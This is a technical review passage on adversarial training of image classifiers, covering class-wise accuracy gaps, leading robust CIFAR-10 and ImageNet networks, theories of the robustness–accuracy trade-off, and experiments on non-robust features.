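An average loss of 8 points can hide a much larger loss for some classes. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) reports error rates for a CIFAR-10 network trained against PGD:

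| Class | Error on clean images | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 32.8% | 82.4% |
| Car | 6.1% | 34.3% |
| Average of all ten | 15.5% | 56.4% |

After adversarial training, cats account for about a fifth of the errors on clean images, although they make up only a tenth of the test images. Normal training also does worst on cats and dogs and best on cars and ships, but the differences between classes are small. Adversarial training raised clean error much more for cats and dogs than for cars and ships, and it reduced error under attack less for cats and dogs. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) also found larger differences between classes in a ResNet-18 after adversarial training.

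*Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that on CIFAR-10, the variance in accuracy between classes was 28 times as large after adversarial training as after normal training, and the gap between the best and worst class was 5 times as large. However, these figures compare the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy with the normally trained network's clean accuracy. Classes can't differ much when nearly all of them are above 90%, whereas robust accuracies near 50% can vary widely in both directions. The clean error rates in the table are better evidence that the loss of clean accuracy is uneven across classes.

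Adversarial training also raised clean error on ImageNet, by 54% relative to normal training, and widened the existing differences between classes, according to *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training* (2025). The networks still made similar types of mistakes, so adversarial training seems mostly to amplify difficulties that normal training already has.

Methods that emphasize weak classes help only partly. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) compares several of them on CIFAR-10 with a WRN-34-10. Its own method, CODAT, averaged 83.9% clean accuracy, with 73.1% on the worst class. Under AutoAttack, the figures were 50.2% and 33.4%. Another method, CFOL, had a higher average clean accuracy (86.1%) but a lower worst-class accuracy, at 71.4% on clean images and 27.8% under AutoAttack.

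### The best current networks

The most robust CIFAR-10 network in VanillaBench at 8/255 has 75.3% robust accuracy and 93.6% clean accuracy. It is the WRN-94-16 of Bartoldson and colleagues with an added step called MeanSparse, which replaces feature values close to their average with that average. The step is meant to remove the small changes that an attack produces inside the network.

The improvement disappears under a stronger attack. MeanSparse makes parts of the network flat, so a gradient attack gets no useful gradients from them. When the attack used approximate gradients instead, robust accuracy fell to 73.1%, slightly below the original network's 73.7%. In the model list of Croce and colleagues, the MeanSparse versions of the leading CIFAR-100 and ImageNet networks are also slightly less robust than the originals.

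With MeanSparse set aside, these were the most robust single convolutional networks on RobustBench in spring 2026:

| Dataset and budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | WRN-94-16 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-10, l-2 0.5 | WRN-70-16 | 95.5% | 85.0% |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | WRN-70-16 | 75.2% | 42.7% |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | ConvNeXt-L | 78.0% | 58.5% |

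Transformers now outperform convolutional networks on the small datasets. Wu and colleagues' large transformer, ViT-L/2, reached 95.8% clean and 75.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 82.5% and 44.1% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet the two designs are close. In the model list, the medium-sized ConvNeXt from *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) has 75.9% clean and 56.1% robust accuracy, and the paper's transformer of similar size has 76.3% and 54.7%.

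### Combining a robust and a normal classifier

In all three l-infinity comparisons, the adversarially trained models with the highest clean accuracy in the model list combine a robust classifier with a normally trained one. RobustBench lists one such system, MixedNUTS, at 83.1% clean and 41.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100. That is 8 points more clean accuracy and about 1 point less robust accuracy than the robust WRN-70-16 in the table above.

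The simplest combination is a weighted average of the two classifiers' probabilities. Suppose the robust classifier has a weight of 0.6 and the normal one 0.4. On a clean photograph of a dog, the robust classifier gives "cat" 45% and "dog" 40%, while the normal classifier gives "dog" 99%. The average gives "dog" about 64%, which corrects the robust classifier's mistake.

Suppose an attack makes the normal classifier give "cat" 99%, while the robust classifier still gives "dog" 90% and "cat" 5%. The average gives "dog" about 54% and "cat" about 43%, so the answer is still right. With equal weights, "cat" would have won. In general, an attacker who fully controls the normal classifier can shift the difference between two classes by at most 40 points. The robust classifier's answer is therefore safe if 0.6 times its lead over every other class is more than 40 points, which requires a lead of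 more than about 67 points.

This works best if the robust classifier is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Robust classifiers tend to be, but their confidence is often too low to outweigh the other network's wrong answer when an attack fools it. MixedNUTS therefore transforms the robust classifier's scores to widen the gap between its more and less confident answers, without retraining either network. Another system, adaptive smoothing, uses a third network to choose the weights for each image. On CIFAR-100, its clean accuracy of 85.2% is higher than that of MixedNUTS, but its robust accuracy of 38.7% is lower.

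The normal classifier supplies the extra clean accuracy that narrows the gap, so the smaller gap does not mean that adversarial training lowers the robust network's own clean accuracy any less. In these systems, the normal classifier is a large ResNet-152 trained with additional data. The combined system also has to run both networks on every image.

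## Is the loss of clean accuracy unavoidable?

Adversarial training has lowered clean accuracy in nearly every published comparison on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but the loss is unavoidable only if no robust classifier can be as accurate as the best normal one. If such a classifier exists, the loss must come from the training data, the network or the training objective, and improving these could remove it.

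### A problem in which every classifier must choose

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a classification problem in which the loss of clean accuracy is unavoidable. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. The remaining features, say 100 of them, are weak, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0.3y and standard deviation 1.

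A single weak feature has the correct sign only 62% of the time. The average of all 100 also has mean 0.3y, but its standard deviation is only 0.1, so its sign is wrong only when the noise exceeds three standard deviations. A classifier that uses this average is right 99.9% of the time.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.6 can subtract 0.6y from each weak feature. This moves the mean from 0.3y to −0.3y, and the accuracy of the average drops to about 0.1%. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.6 cannot reverse its sign. A classifier that uses only it is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

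A smaller budget has the same effect when there are more weak features. With 3,072 of them, a mean of 0.054 would give the same clean accuracy, and a budget of 0.11 would reverse the sign of that mean.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that no cleverer classifier escapes the choice. If p is the strong feature's reliability and δ is the classifier's clean error, then

robust accuracy ≤ p/(1 − p) · δ

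For p = 0.95, the limit is 19δ. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the limit is also 95%, which the strong feature reaches on its own. The proof compares the classifier's behaviour on clean and attacked examples:

1. The attack gives the weak features exactly the distribution they have in the other class. On clean examples they indicate the true class, and on attacked examples they indicate the wrong one.
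2. Let q be the probability that the classifier follows the strong feature when the strong and weak features disagree. Let r be the probability that it goes against both when they agree.
3. The clean error is (1 − p)q + pr, because the classifier is wrong whenever it goes against the weak features.
4. Under attack, going against the weak features is correct. The robust accuracy is therefore pq + (1 − p)r.
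5. Multiplying the clean error by p/(1 − p) gives pq + p²r/(1 − p). This is at least as large as the robust accuracy, because p is at least one half.

The bound holds for any classifier and any amount of training data, but photographs may not resemble this problem. A linear classifier trained to tell 5s from 7s in MNIST behaved as predicted. Normal training gave weight even to pixels that were barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training ignored pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold.

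Tsipras and colleagues also tested whether clean accuracy falls only because adversarial training leaves out clean images. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, making half of each batch clean raised clean accuracy from 79.6% to 84.7% but lowered robust accuracy from 41.9% to 37.6%. Normal training reached 92.2% clean accuracy, so most of the loss remained.

People classify photographs accurately and barely notice such small changes, which shows that a classifier can be robust at human accuracy. But Tsipras and colleagues argue that people are less accurate than the best networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use fragile signals that people ignore. Human vision therefore doesn't show that a classifier can be robust at the 99.5% accuracy that the best normal CIFAR-10 classifier reaches.

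### The distance between classes

Another argument that a classifier can be both accurate and robust is based on distances between images. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) computed the l-infinity distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class. The table gives the smallest distances they found. Restricted ImageNet groups some ImageNet classes into a few broad kinds of animal.

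| Dataset | Budget | Twice the budget | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from test to training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

For SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, these figures leave out a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. Every distance is more than twice the budget. The MNIST result would also hold at the more common budget of 0.3.

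Yang and colleagues proved that if all possible images of different classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and robust to any change smaller than r. It assigns each input to the class that contains the nearest possible image. A change smaller than r leaves an image less than r from its own class and more than r from every other class, so the answer stays the same. For CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106, or about 27/255, more than three times the largest change usually allowed.

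This classifier requires every possible image of each class, but a learner has only the training images. The measured distances show only that a new cat image is some distance from every dog image in the training set, not that it is closer to another cat than to a dog.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that separation in a sample does not guarantee separation in the whole distribution. A sample of 50,000 examples from the problem of Tsipras and colleagues would easily pass the separation test, because the closest two examples with different labels would typically be about 2 apart, more than three times the budget of 0.6. Yet no classifier for that problem can be both accurate and robust on new examples. With many features, two examples almost always differ a lot in at least one of them, so the l-infinity distance between examples can be large even when an attack can erase most of the evidence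 about the class. The separation measurements therefore do not rule out an inherent loss of clean accuracy.

Some evidence also counts against complete separation. In the human study by Bartoldson and colleagues, attacks within 8/255 made about 7% of CIFAR-10 test images unrecognisable or turned them into something else. But such images are rare among real photographs, so they limit robust accuracy more directly than clean accuracy.

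Yang and colleagues attribute the remaining gap mainly to poor generalisation. Their CIFAR-10 network trained against PGD classified 99.8% of clean training images correctly but only 83.5% of clean test images. Under attack, the figures were 93.5% and 43.5%. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, narrowed these gaps. On SVHN, adding dropout to TRADES (β = 3) raised robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4% and clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1%, compared with 96.7% for normal training with dropout. On CIFAR-10, adding dropout to TRADES raised clean accuracy only from 85.6% to 86.4%, still more than 7 points below normal training.

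### Too little data

Learning from a limited number of examples can lower clean accuracy even when the best possible predictor is perfectly accurate and robust. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues showed this in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), using a linear model that predicts a number from three inputs.

Suppose the true weights are (1, 0, 1), and the attacker can add (1, 1, −1) to any input. This never changes the true answer, because 1 × 1 + 0 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 0. The only training example is (0, 0, 1), whose answer is 1. Of the many weight vectors that fit it, training picks the shortest, (0, 0, 1). If the training set also includes the attacked version of the example, (1, 1, 0), with the same answer, the shortest vector that fits both is (0.5, 0.5, 1).

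The new weights are robust, since the attack no longer changes the prediction. But they give the second input a weight of 0.5 when it should be zero. If that input varies much more than the first, this mistake greatly increases the clean error, measured as the average squared error. The table assumes independent inputs with a mean of zero and variances of 1 and 10 for the first two.

| Training | Weights | Clean error | Change in prediction under attack |
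|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| With the attacked example | (0.5, 0.5, 1) | 2.75 | 0 |
| Robust self-training | (0.91, 0.09, 1) | 0.09 | 0 |
| True weights | (1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 |

The attacked example increased the clean error even though its answer was correct, because the learner favors short weight vectors regardless of how much each input varies. With enough independent examples to determine all three weights, both kinds of training would find the true weights.

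Robust self-training, the third row, uses unlabelled inputs to correct this preference. It has two steps:

1. Train a model normally on the labelled examples, and use it to label a large number of unlabelled inputs.
2. Train a second model robustly on both sets, which keeps its predictions close to those of the normal model on typical inputs.

In the example, the second step chooses the robust weights whose predictions differ least from the normal model's. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that in noise-free linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, weights chosen this way never have a higher clean error than normally trained weights, and their robust error equals their clean error.

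They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images. Robust accuracy here is accuracy under a 20-step gradient attack at 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Normal self-training | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training with PGD | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | 89.7% | 63.1% |

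With PGD, the method recovered 4.5 of the 7.9 points of clean accuracy lost. But the unlabelled images also improved normal training, and the loss was still 4.6 points compared with normal self-training. When Yang and colleagues used a version of the method without these images, clean accuracy was only 84% to 85%, compared with 93.8% for normal training.

If finite data is the cause, the loss should shrink as the training set grows. Raghunathan and colleagues found that it did on CIFAR-10, and *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) found the same in a simulated curve-fitting problem. Tsipras and colleagues instead found that adversarial training sometimes improved clean accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, and that the loss appeared only as the training set grew.

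The two trends may belong to different parts of the same curve. Raghunathan and colleagues describe theoretical work by Min and colleagues (2020) in which, under a weak attack, the loss of clean accuracy first grows with the number of examples and then shrinks to zero. Under a strong attack that can change the correct answer, the loss remains even with unlimited data. The answer to the disagreement over data therefore depends on whether the usual attack budgets are weak or strong in this sense.

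Robustness to other kinds of change need not reduce clean accuracy. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained networks to withstand rotations of up to 30 degrees and small shifts, clean accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.0%, and robust self-training raised it to 95.8%. Objects in photographs naturally vary in angle and position, so learning to handle these changes may also help the network classify clean images.

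### Classifiers that are too simple

An accurate robust classifier might exist but be too complex for the networks that people train. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, gave examples in which this complexity alone causes the loss of clean accuracy. In the first, each input value is +1 or −1 and matches the label 51% of the time, and the attacker can change each value by up to 0.5. A simple classifier predicts the label from the sign of the sum of some of the values.

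| Values added up | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 51% |
| 11 | 53% | 4% |
| 40,000 | Over 99.99% | Almost 0% |

The attack lowers the total by half the number of values used, so the classifier survives only if more than three quarters of them match the label. Nakkiran proved that for every classifier of this type,

robust error + (clean error)^γ ≥ 1

for some constant γ, so as the clean error approaches zero, the robust error approaches 100%. Yet rounding each value to +1 or −1 first undoes the attack, as in the similar model of Schmidt and colleagues. The trade-off comes entirely from restricting the classifier to simple sums.

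In Nakkiran's second example, robustness requires far more added complexity than rounding. The input is a string of n zeros and ones, followed by one extra number that encodes the label as a faint signal. The label is also a function of the string, but the function is so irregular that computing it takes time exponential in n. A normal classifier can read the extra number and be right every time. An attacker can erase that number, so a robust classifier has to compute the function. Nakkiran concedes that such an extreme function is unlikely to occur in nature, but suggests that a function too hard for networks of a given size would have the same effect.

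Larger networks lose less clean accuracy, as in the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues. But Raghunathan and colleagues argue that limited capacity is unlikely to cause the loss, because deep networks can fit even random labels.

However, Li and Li showed that a network can memorise how to resist attacks on its training images with far fewer weights than true robustness may require. A network could therefore reach the high robust training accuracy that Yang and colleagues measured and still be too simple to be robust in general.

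### A loss that penalises the right probabilities

The training objective itself may also push a network away from the most accurate answer. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, write the usual robust error as

the average over x of { the maximum over x′ of KL( p(x), f(x′) ) }

where p(x) is the true class probabilities for image x, f(x′) is the network's prediction for the altered image, and KL is the divergence used in TRADES. The error is zero only if the prediction at every altered image equals the true probabilities at the original one. If the true probabilities vary within the budget, even a network that predicted them perfectly would be penalised.

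Suppose two images are equally common, and an attacker can turn either into the other within the perturbation budget. The first shows a cat with probability 90% and the second with probability 60%. A network that outputs these probabilities has a robust error of 0.27, while one that outputs 75% for both has a robust error of 0.06. Adversarial training therefore favours the less accurate probabilities.

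Pang and colleagues propose a self-consistent robust error, or SCORE, which replaces p(x) with p(x′). The network now has to match the true probabilities at the altered image, so a network that outputs those probabilities has zero error. In a one-dimensional simulation with 60,000 examples, training with the usual error converged to an overly smooth curve, while training with SCORE came close to the true curve.

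For photographs, nobody knows the true probabilities at altered images. Pang and colleagues get around this by measuring the difference between predictions with a true distance instead of KL. If R is the usual robust error and S is the new one, both measured with this distance, then

|R − C| ≤ S ≤ R + C

Here C is the average, over images, of the largest change in the true probabilities within the budget. Reducing R at first lowers the upper limit on S. Once R is below C, reducing it further raises the lower limit on S, so S must eventually increase. In the simulation, S began to rise when R fell to about 0.12, the value of C. This suggests another possible cause of robust overfitting, but C is unknown for real datasets.

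In practice, Pang and colleagues replace KL divergence with squared error. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results with TRADES, where robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack. Both WRN-28-10 networks were trained with squared error and 1 million synthetic images.

| Network | Loss and β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | KL, 6 | 81.5% | 49.1% |
| ResNet-18 | Squared error, 6 | 83.5% | 49.4% |
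| WRN-28-10 | Squared error, 6 | 86.6% | 60.8% |
| WRN-28-10 | Squared error, 3 | 88.6% | 60.9% |

A WRN-28-10 from earlier work, trained with KL on the same number of synthetic images, reached 86.0% and 60.7%. Most of the larger network's improvement therefore came with the lower β, which might have helped the KL version too.

Changing the loss also cannot show whether the trade-off is inherent. Pang and colleagues assume that the most likely class stays the same for every perturbation within the budget, even if its probability varies. Under that assumption, a classifier that outputs the true probabilities already has the best possible clean and robust accuracy, and SCORE does not change how either accuracy is measured. The assumption fails in the problem of Tsipras and colleagues, where the attack changes the most likely class. Pang and colleagues also expect some trade-off to remain whenever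 training data is limited.

### How far the boundary moves

In *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (October 2026) used a mathematical analysis to measure the effect of robustness by how far it moves the boundary between two classes. They compared the Bayes classifier, which is the most accurate possible, with the classifier that has the lowest possible robust error, and they allowed classifiers of any complexity.

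The researchers define the distance between the two classifiers as the furthest that any point one classifier assigns to a class lies from the region the other assigns to that class. Within any bounded region, this distance is at most a constant times ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth, and a constant times √ε if it has corners. The result assumes that the more likely class becomes clearly more likely with distance from the boundary. An earlier bound by two of the same researchers used ε to the power 1/(d + 2), where d is the number of input values, which is almost useless for images.

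The new exponents do not depend on d, but the constants do. For a smooth boundary, the constant is typically proportional to d. A CIFAR-10 image has d = 3,072 values, so with a budget of ε = 8/255, d times ε is about 96, while pixels range only from 0 to 1. Unless the constant's other factors are very small, the bound does not restrict where the boundary can move.

Morris and colleagues also proved a version for finite datasets, but the required number of examples grows roughly as (1/ε) to the power 2d for a smooth boundary. For CIFAR-10, that number would have more than 9,000 digits. The theorem assumes data spread over a whole region of pixel space. Photographs occupy a tiny part of it, so the number needed in practice may be far lower.

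The result doesn't contradict the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, which covers every classifier, although Morris and colleagues describe it as a theorem about linear classifiers. The two results differ in the size of the budget relative to the signal. With a budget of 0.1 instead of 0.6, averaging the 100 weak features would give 97.7% robust accuracy. The loss of clean accuracy can therefore vanish as the budget shrinks, yet be large at the budget people use.

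### Weaker attacks on borderline images

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, tried to narrow the gap by treating images near the class boundary differently. They defined these as images that the network classifies correctly but misclassifies under an attack with a tenth of the usual budget. Weakening the training attack on these images hardly affected the robustness of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and weakening it by an appropriate amount improved clean accuracy. Weakening it on the other images made the network much less robust.

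RAAT uses weaker attacks on borderline images during training and adds a consistency term. For this term, RAAT makes two randomly modified copies of each image, attacks both, and blends the results. The term encourages the network's prediction for the blend to match the blend of its predictions for the two copies before the attack.

Compared with PGD training, RAAT raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 82.9% to 83.7% and its accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.7% to 47.9%. On a WRN-28-10, clean accuracy stayed at 87.5%, while robust accuracy rose from 51.0% to 51.8%. The experiments suggest that some attacks during training reduce clean accuracy without adding robustness, but avoiding them recovers only a small part of the loss.

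### Observations that would separate the accounts

Most of these explanations can be true together. Too little data, too simple a network and a loss function that penalises the right probabilities could each reduce clean accuracy. All three are compatible with the existence of a classifier that is both accurate and robust. Only the explanation from Tsipras and colleagues rules this out, and even then an inherent drop of 1 or 2 points could occur alongside a larger, avoidable one.

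The most informative experiment would train the same large network normally and adversarially on ever more data. The gap in clean accuracy should approach zero if finite data is the whole cause, and level off above zero if part of the loss is inherent. The WRN-28-10 trained adversarially on 20 million synthetic images comes close to the clean accuracy of normal training, which supports the finite-data explanation. But the normally trained baseline did not use those images, and synthetic images are not a substitute for an unlimited supply of photographs.

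Varying the network's size at each amount of data would test Nakkiran's account, which predicts that small networks keep a gap however much data they have. Researchers could test Pang and colleagues' account by training on labels that record how often people disagree about each image. Changing the loss should then help most on ambiguous images.

The effect of the perturbation budget is a less useful guide to whether the loss is unavoidable. Tsipras and colleagues found that clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 92.2% to 89.6%, 86.5% and 79.6% as the budget rose to 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. An inherent trade-off would produce this pattern if images contain signals of many different strengths, but so would a shortage of data or capacity that worsens as the budget grows. A more distinctive prediction of an inherent trade-off is that the signals adversarial training discards should help to classify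 new images. Experiments on non-robust features can test this directly.

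## Are the signals that adversarial training discards useful?

Many of the discarded signals are useful. Normally trained networks rely partly on faint patterns that help classify new images but can be reversed by a small attack. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues demonstrated this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) by training networks on altered images. Later experiments narrowed the claim by showing that some adversarial examples don't involve useful patterns. It is unclear how much of the loss of accuracy on clean images comes from discarding these patterns.

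### Useful and robustly useful features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of 1 over the data. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

the average over (x, y) of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if it still tends to agree after the worst change within the budget:

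the average over (x, y) of { the minimum over δ of y · f(x + δ) } ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful, non-robust feature correlates with the label on ordinary inputs, but its average correlation under attack is negative. In the artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues, an attack with a budget of 0.6 lowers the strong feature's usefulness from 0.90 to 0.30. The same attack lowers the average of the 100 weak features, after scaling, from 0.95 to −0.95. Nothing in normal training favors the strong feature, since the loss depends only on how well the features predict the label.

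### Images rebuilt from a robust network

If non-robust features make networks vulnerable, removing them from the training images should make a normally trained network more robust. Ilyas and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10:

1. Train a ResNet-50 adversarially with an l-2 budget of 0.5.
2. For each training image, record the output of the network's last layer before the class scores.
3. Take another training image at random and adjust its pixels until it produces nearly the same output.
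4. Give the adjusted image the label of the image from step 2, and train a new network normally on the results.

The starting image is random, so any pattern left over from it should be unrelated to the new label. As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure with a normally trained network in step 1.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, l-2 0.25 | Robust accuracy, l-2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
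| Normal, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Normal, images rebuilt from the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Normal, images rebuilt from the normal network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Normal training on the images rebuilt from the robust network gave substantial robustness without any attacks during training, but much less than adversarial training gave. At the smaller budget, the new network's robust accuracy was 77% on its own training images, 62% on similarly rebuilt test images and 48% on ordinary test images. The shortfall therefore came partly from overfitting and partly from the difference between rebuilt and ordinary images.

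### Images with the wrong labels

The relabelling experiment tests whether non-robust features are useful by themselves. Ilyas and colleagues attacked each training image with an l-2 budget of 0.5 until a normally trained network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, then labelled the image with that class. In one version they chose the wrong class at random, and in the other they used the next class in the list, so every cat was labelled "deer" and every deer "dog". The images look almost unchanged to a person, so the labels look wrong.

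They trained a new network normally on these images and tested it on ordinary test images with the correct labels. It classified 63.3% correctly after training on the random labels and 43.7% after training on the shifted labels, compared with 10% for guessing.

This is surprising because the training set contains no correctly labelled cat. In the shifted version, the visible content is misleading, since a network that learned from ears and fur would label every test cat a deer. The network gave a shifted label for only 16.2% of test images. It had mostly learned from the perturbations, and what it learned also applied to unperturbed photographs.

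The result rules out the idea that adversarial examples come only from quirks of a particular network, such as overfitting. Suppose a network used a pattern unrelated to the classes of real images. An attack could exploit that pattern, and a new network could learn it from the attacked images, but the new network would do no better than chance on ordinary images.

Replacing the attacked network with an adversarially trained one reversed the result. The new network gave the correct label for only 5.8% of test images and the shifted label for 65.5%. Small attacks on a robust network evidently produce few fragile patterns to learn from.

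The experiment also helps explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the shifted images. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that learned most from these images, as one would expect if those architectures pick up the same fragile patterns as the original network.

### Useful features can still be redundant

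A feature can predict the label without adding information that the other features lack. If every cat with a fragile cat pattern also had clearly visible ears, a network could ignore the pattern without losing accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues give a two-dimensional example in which normal training uses a non-robust feature, yet adversarial training finds a classifier that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

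They also analyse a case with a real cost, in which two classes have normal distributions with opposite means and the same spread. Adversarial training with a small l-2 budget learns the correct means but overestimates the spread. In a direction where the true variance is s, it learns

s/2 + 1/λ + √(s/λ + s²/4)

where λ gets smaller as the budget grows. Suppose 1/λ is 0.1. A variance of 1 becomes 1.19, and a variance of 0.01 becomes 0.137. The classifier's weight on each direction is the mean divided by the variance, so it falls by about a sixth in the first direction and by a factor of nearly 14 in the second. A small but very consistent difference between the classes is excellent evidence on clean data, and it is also the easiest to erase.

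The accuracies for rebuilt images do not show which case describes photographs. Clean accuracy was 10 points lower with images rebuilt from the robust network than with the originals, but it was also 8 points lower with images rebuilt from the normal network. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from the rebuilding itself.

### Leakage and copying

In August 2019, the online journal *Distill* published comments on the work and replies to them. One concern was that the attack might also add traces of robust features. Random labels are unrelated to ear shape, for example, but if the attack gives every image labelled "cat" slightly more cat-like ears, a new network could learn about ears from that weak correlation.

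*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) measured this effect with ten simple features that provably withstand small attacks. After training on the random labels, a linear classifier using only these features reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary test images, compared with a CIFAR-10 total of 63.3%. (Goh gives the total as 88%, which appears to be the result for another dataset.) After training on the shifted labels, the classifier reached 6.8%, which is below chance. The shifted version is therefore the stronger evidence, even though its total accuracy is lower.

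Eric Wallace suggested that the new network was simply copying the old one through its mistakes. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) largely accept this description in *Discussion and Author Responses*, but point out that copying would not produce accuracy on ordinary images unless the copied features were useful there. This answers the objection that the features are not useful, but does not explain how the perturbation conveys them.

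### Adversarial examples without useful features

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that one network misclassifies but ten others, trained from different random weights, still classify correctly. Each attack step lowered the sum of the target network's loss for the wrong class and the other networks' average loss for the correct one.

With a budget of 8/255, these examples fooled the target network 98.6% of the time but transferred to a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD. When Nakkiran repeated the shifted-label experiment with these examples, the new network classified 2.5% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 23.7% with ordinary PGD examples.

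Even the PGD-trained network gave the shifted label for 40.4% of test images, more often than it gave the correct one. Engstrom and colleagues had argued from their results that networks rely more on non-robust features than on robust ones. Nakkiran's figures suggest that this depends on the attack.

A network can also become vulnerable without any fragile pattern in the data. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on entirely black or entirely white images, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel, on a scale from −1 to 1. The ResNet was robust after one epoch, but after it had fitted the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 fooled it on almost every test image.

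Nakkiran also objected that the definition of a non-robust feature is empty. For any robust feature, one can write down another function that gives the same values on all real images but different values on inputs very close to them. That function is useful and non-robust, so every dataset has such features. The relabelling experiment is more informative than the definition, because a network has to learn the pattern and apply it to new images.

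Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that fixing the other causes would not be enough. The distinction matters because giving up a useful feature may lower clean accuracy, while removing a quirk need not.

### How common the two kinds are

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the relabelling experiment and obtained 62.0% and 33.4%. They then estimated how often attacks exploit quirks of one network. For each attacked network, they trained four more with different random seeds and measured how much the attack changed the four networks' average prediction. They scaled the change so that 1 equals the difference between real images of the two classes. A score below 0.1 suggests that the attack exploited a quirk, and the table shows the share of successful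 attacks on CIFAR-10 that scored this low.

| Budget | Normal training | Sharpness-aware training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | | | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | | | 3.5% |

At the usual budget of 8/255, nearly every successful attack on a normal network changes features that other networks share. Quirks of a single network matter mainly for smaller attacks.

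Sharpness-aware training minimises the loss under the worst small change to the weights rather than to the image. It made quirks less common, and earlier work that Crawford and colleagues cite found that it gives some robustness to small attacks without lowering clean accuracy. But it left the shared features as fragile as normal training does. Changing them took an average l-infinity perturbation of about 3/255 with either method, compared with about 13/255 with adversarial training. This fits the idea that adversarial training's drop in accuracy comes from changing the features rather than from removing quirks.

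In these tests, the network that Crawford and colleagues trained on the rebuilt images was much less robust than an adversarially trained one. Its robust accuracy was 42.2% at 3/255 and 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 83.2% and 61.6% for adversarial training. Most of the successful attacks at 8/255 again changed shared features, so the network had learned fragile features from images that were supposed to contain only robust ones. Adversarial training therefore doesn't discard a fixed set of patterns that someone could filter out of the images beforehand, because robustness also depends on how the network computes its features.

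### Other ways of learning

Perhaps a truly useful feature should help with more than predicting labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on rebuilt images in four ways. One was ordinary classification, and the other three used no labels: matching two altered copies of an image (contrastive learning), filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. The researchers then trained a linear classifier on each network's internal features and compared its accuracy with the accuracy obtained using original images.

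On CIFAR-10, images rebuilt from a robust network kept at least 79% of the original accuracy under every method, while those rebuilt from a normal network kept only 31% under the worst. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning.

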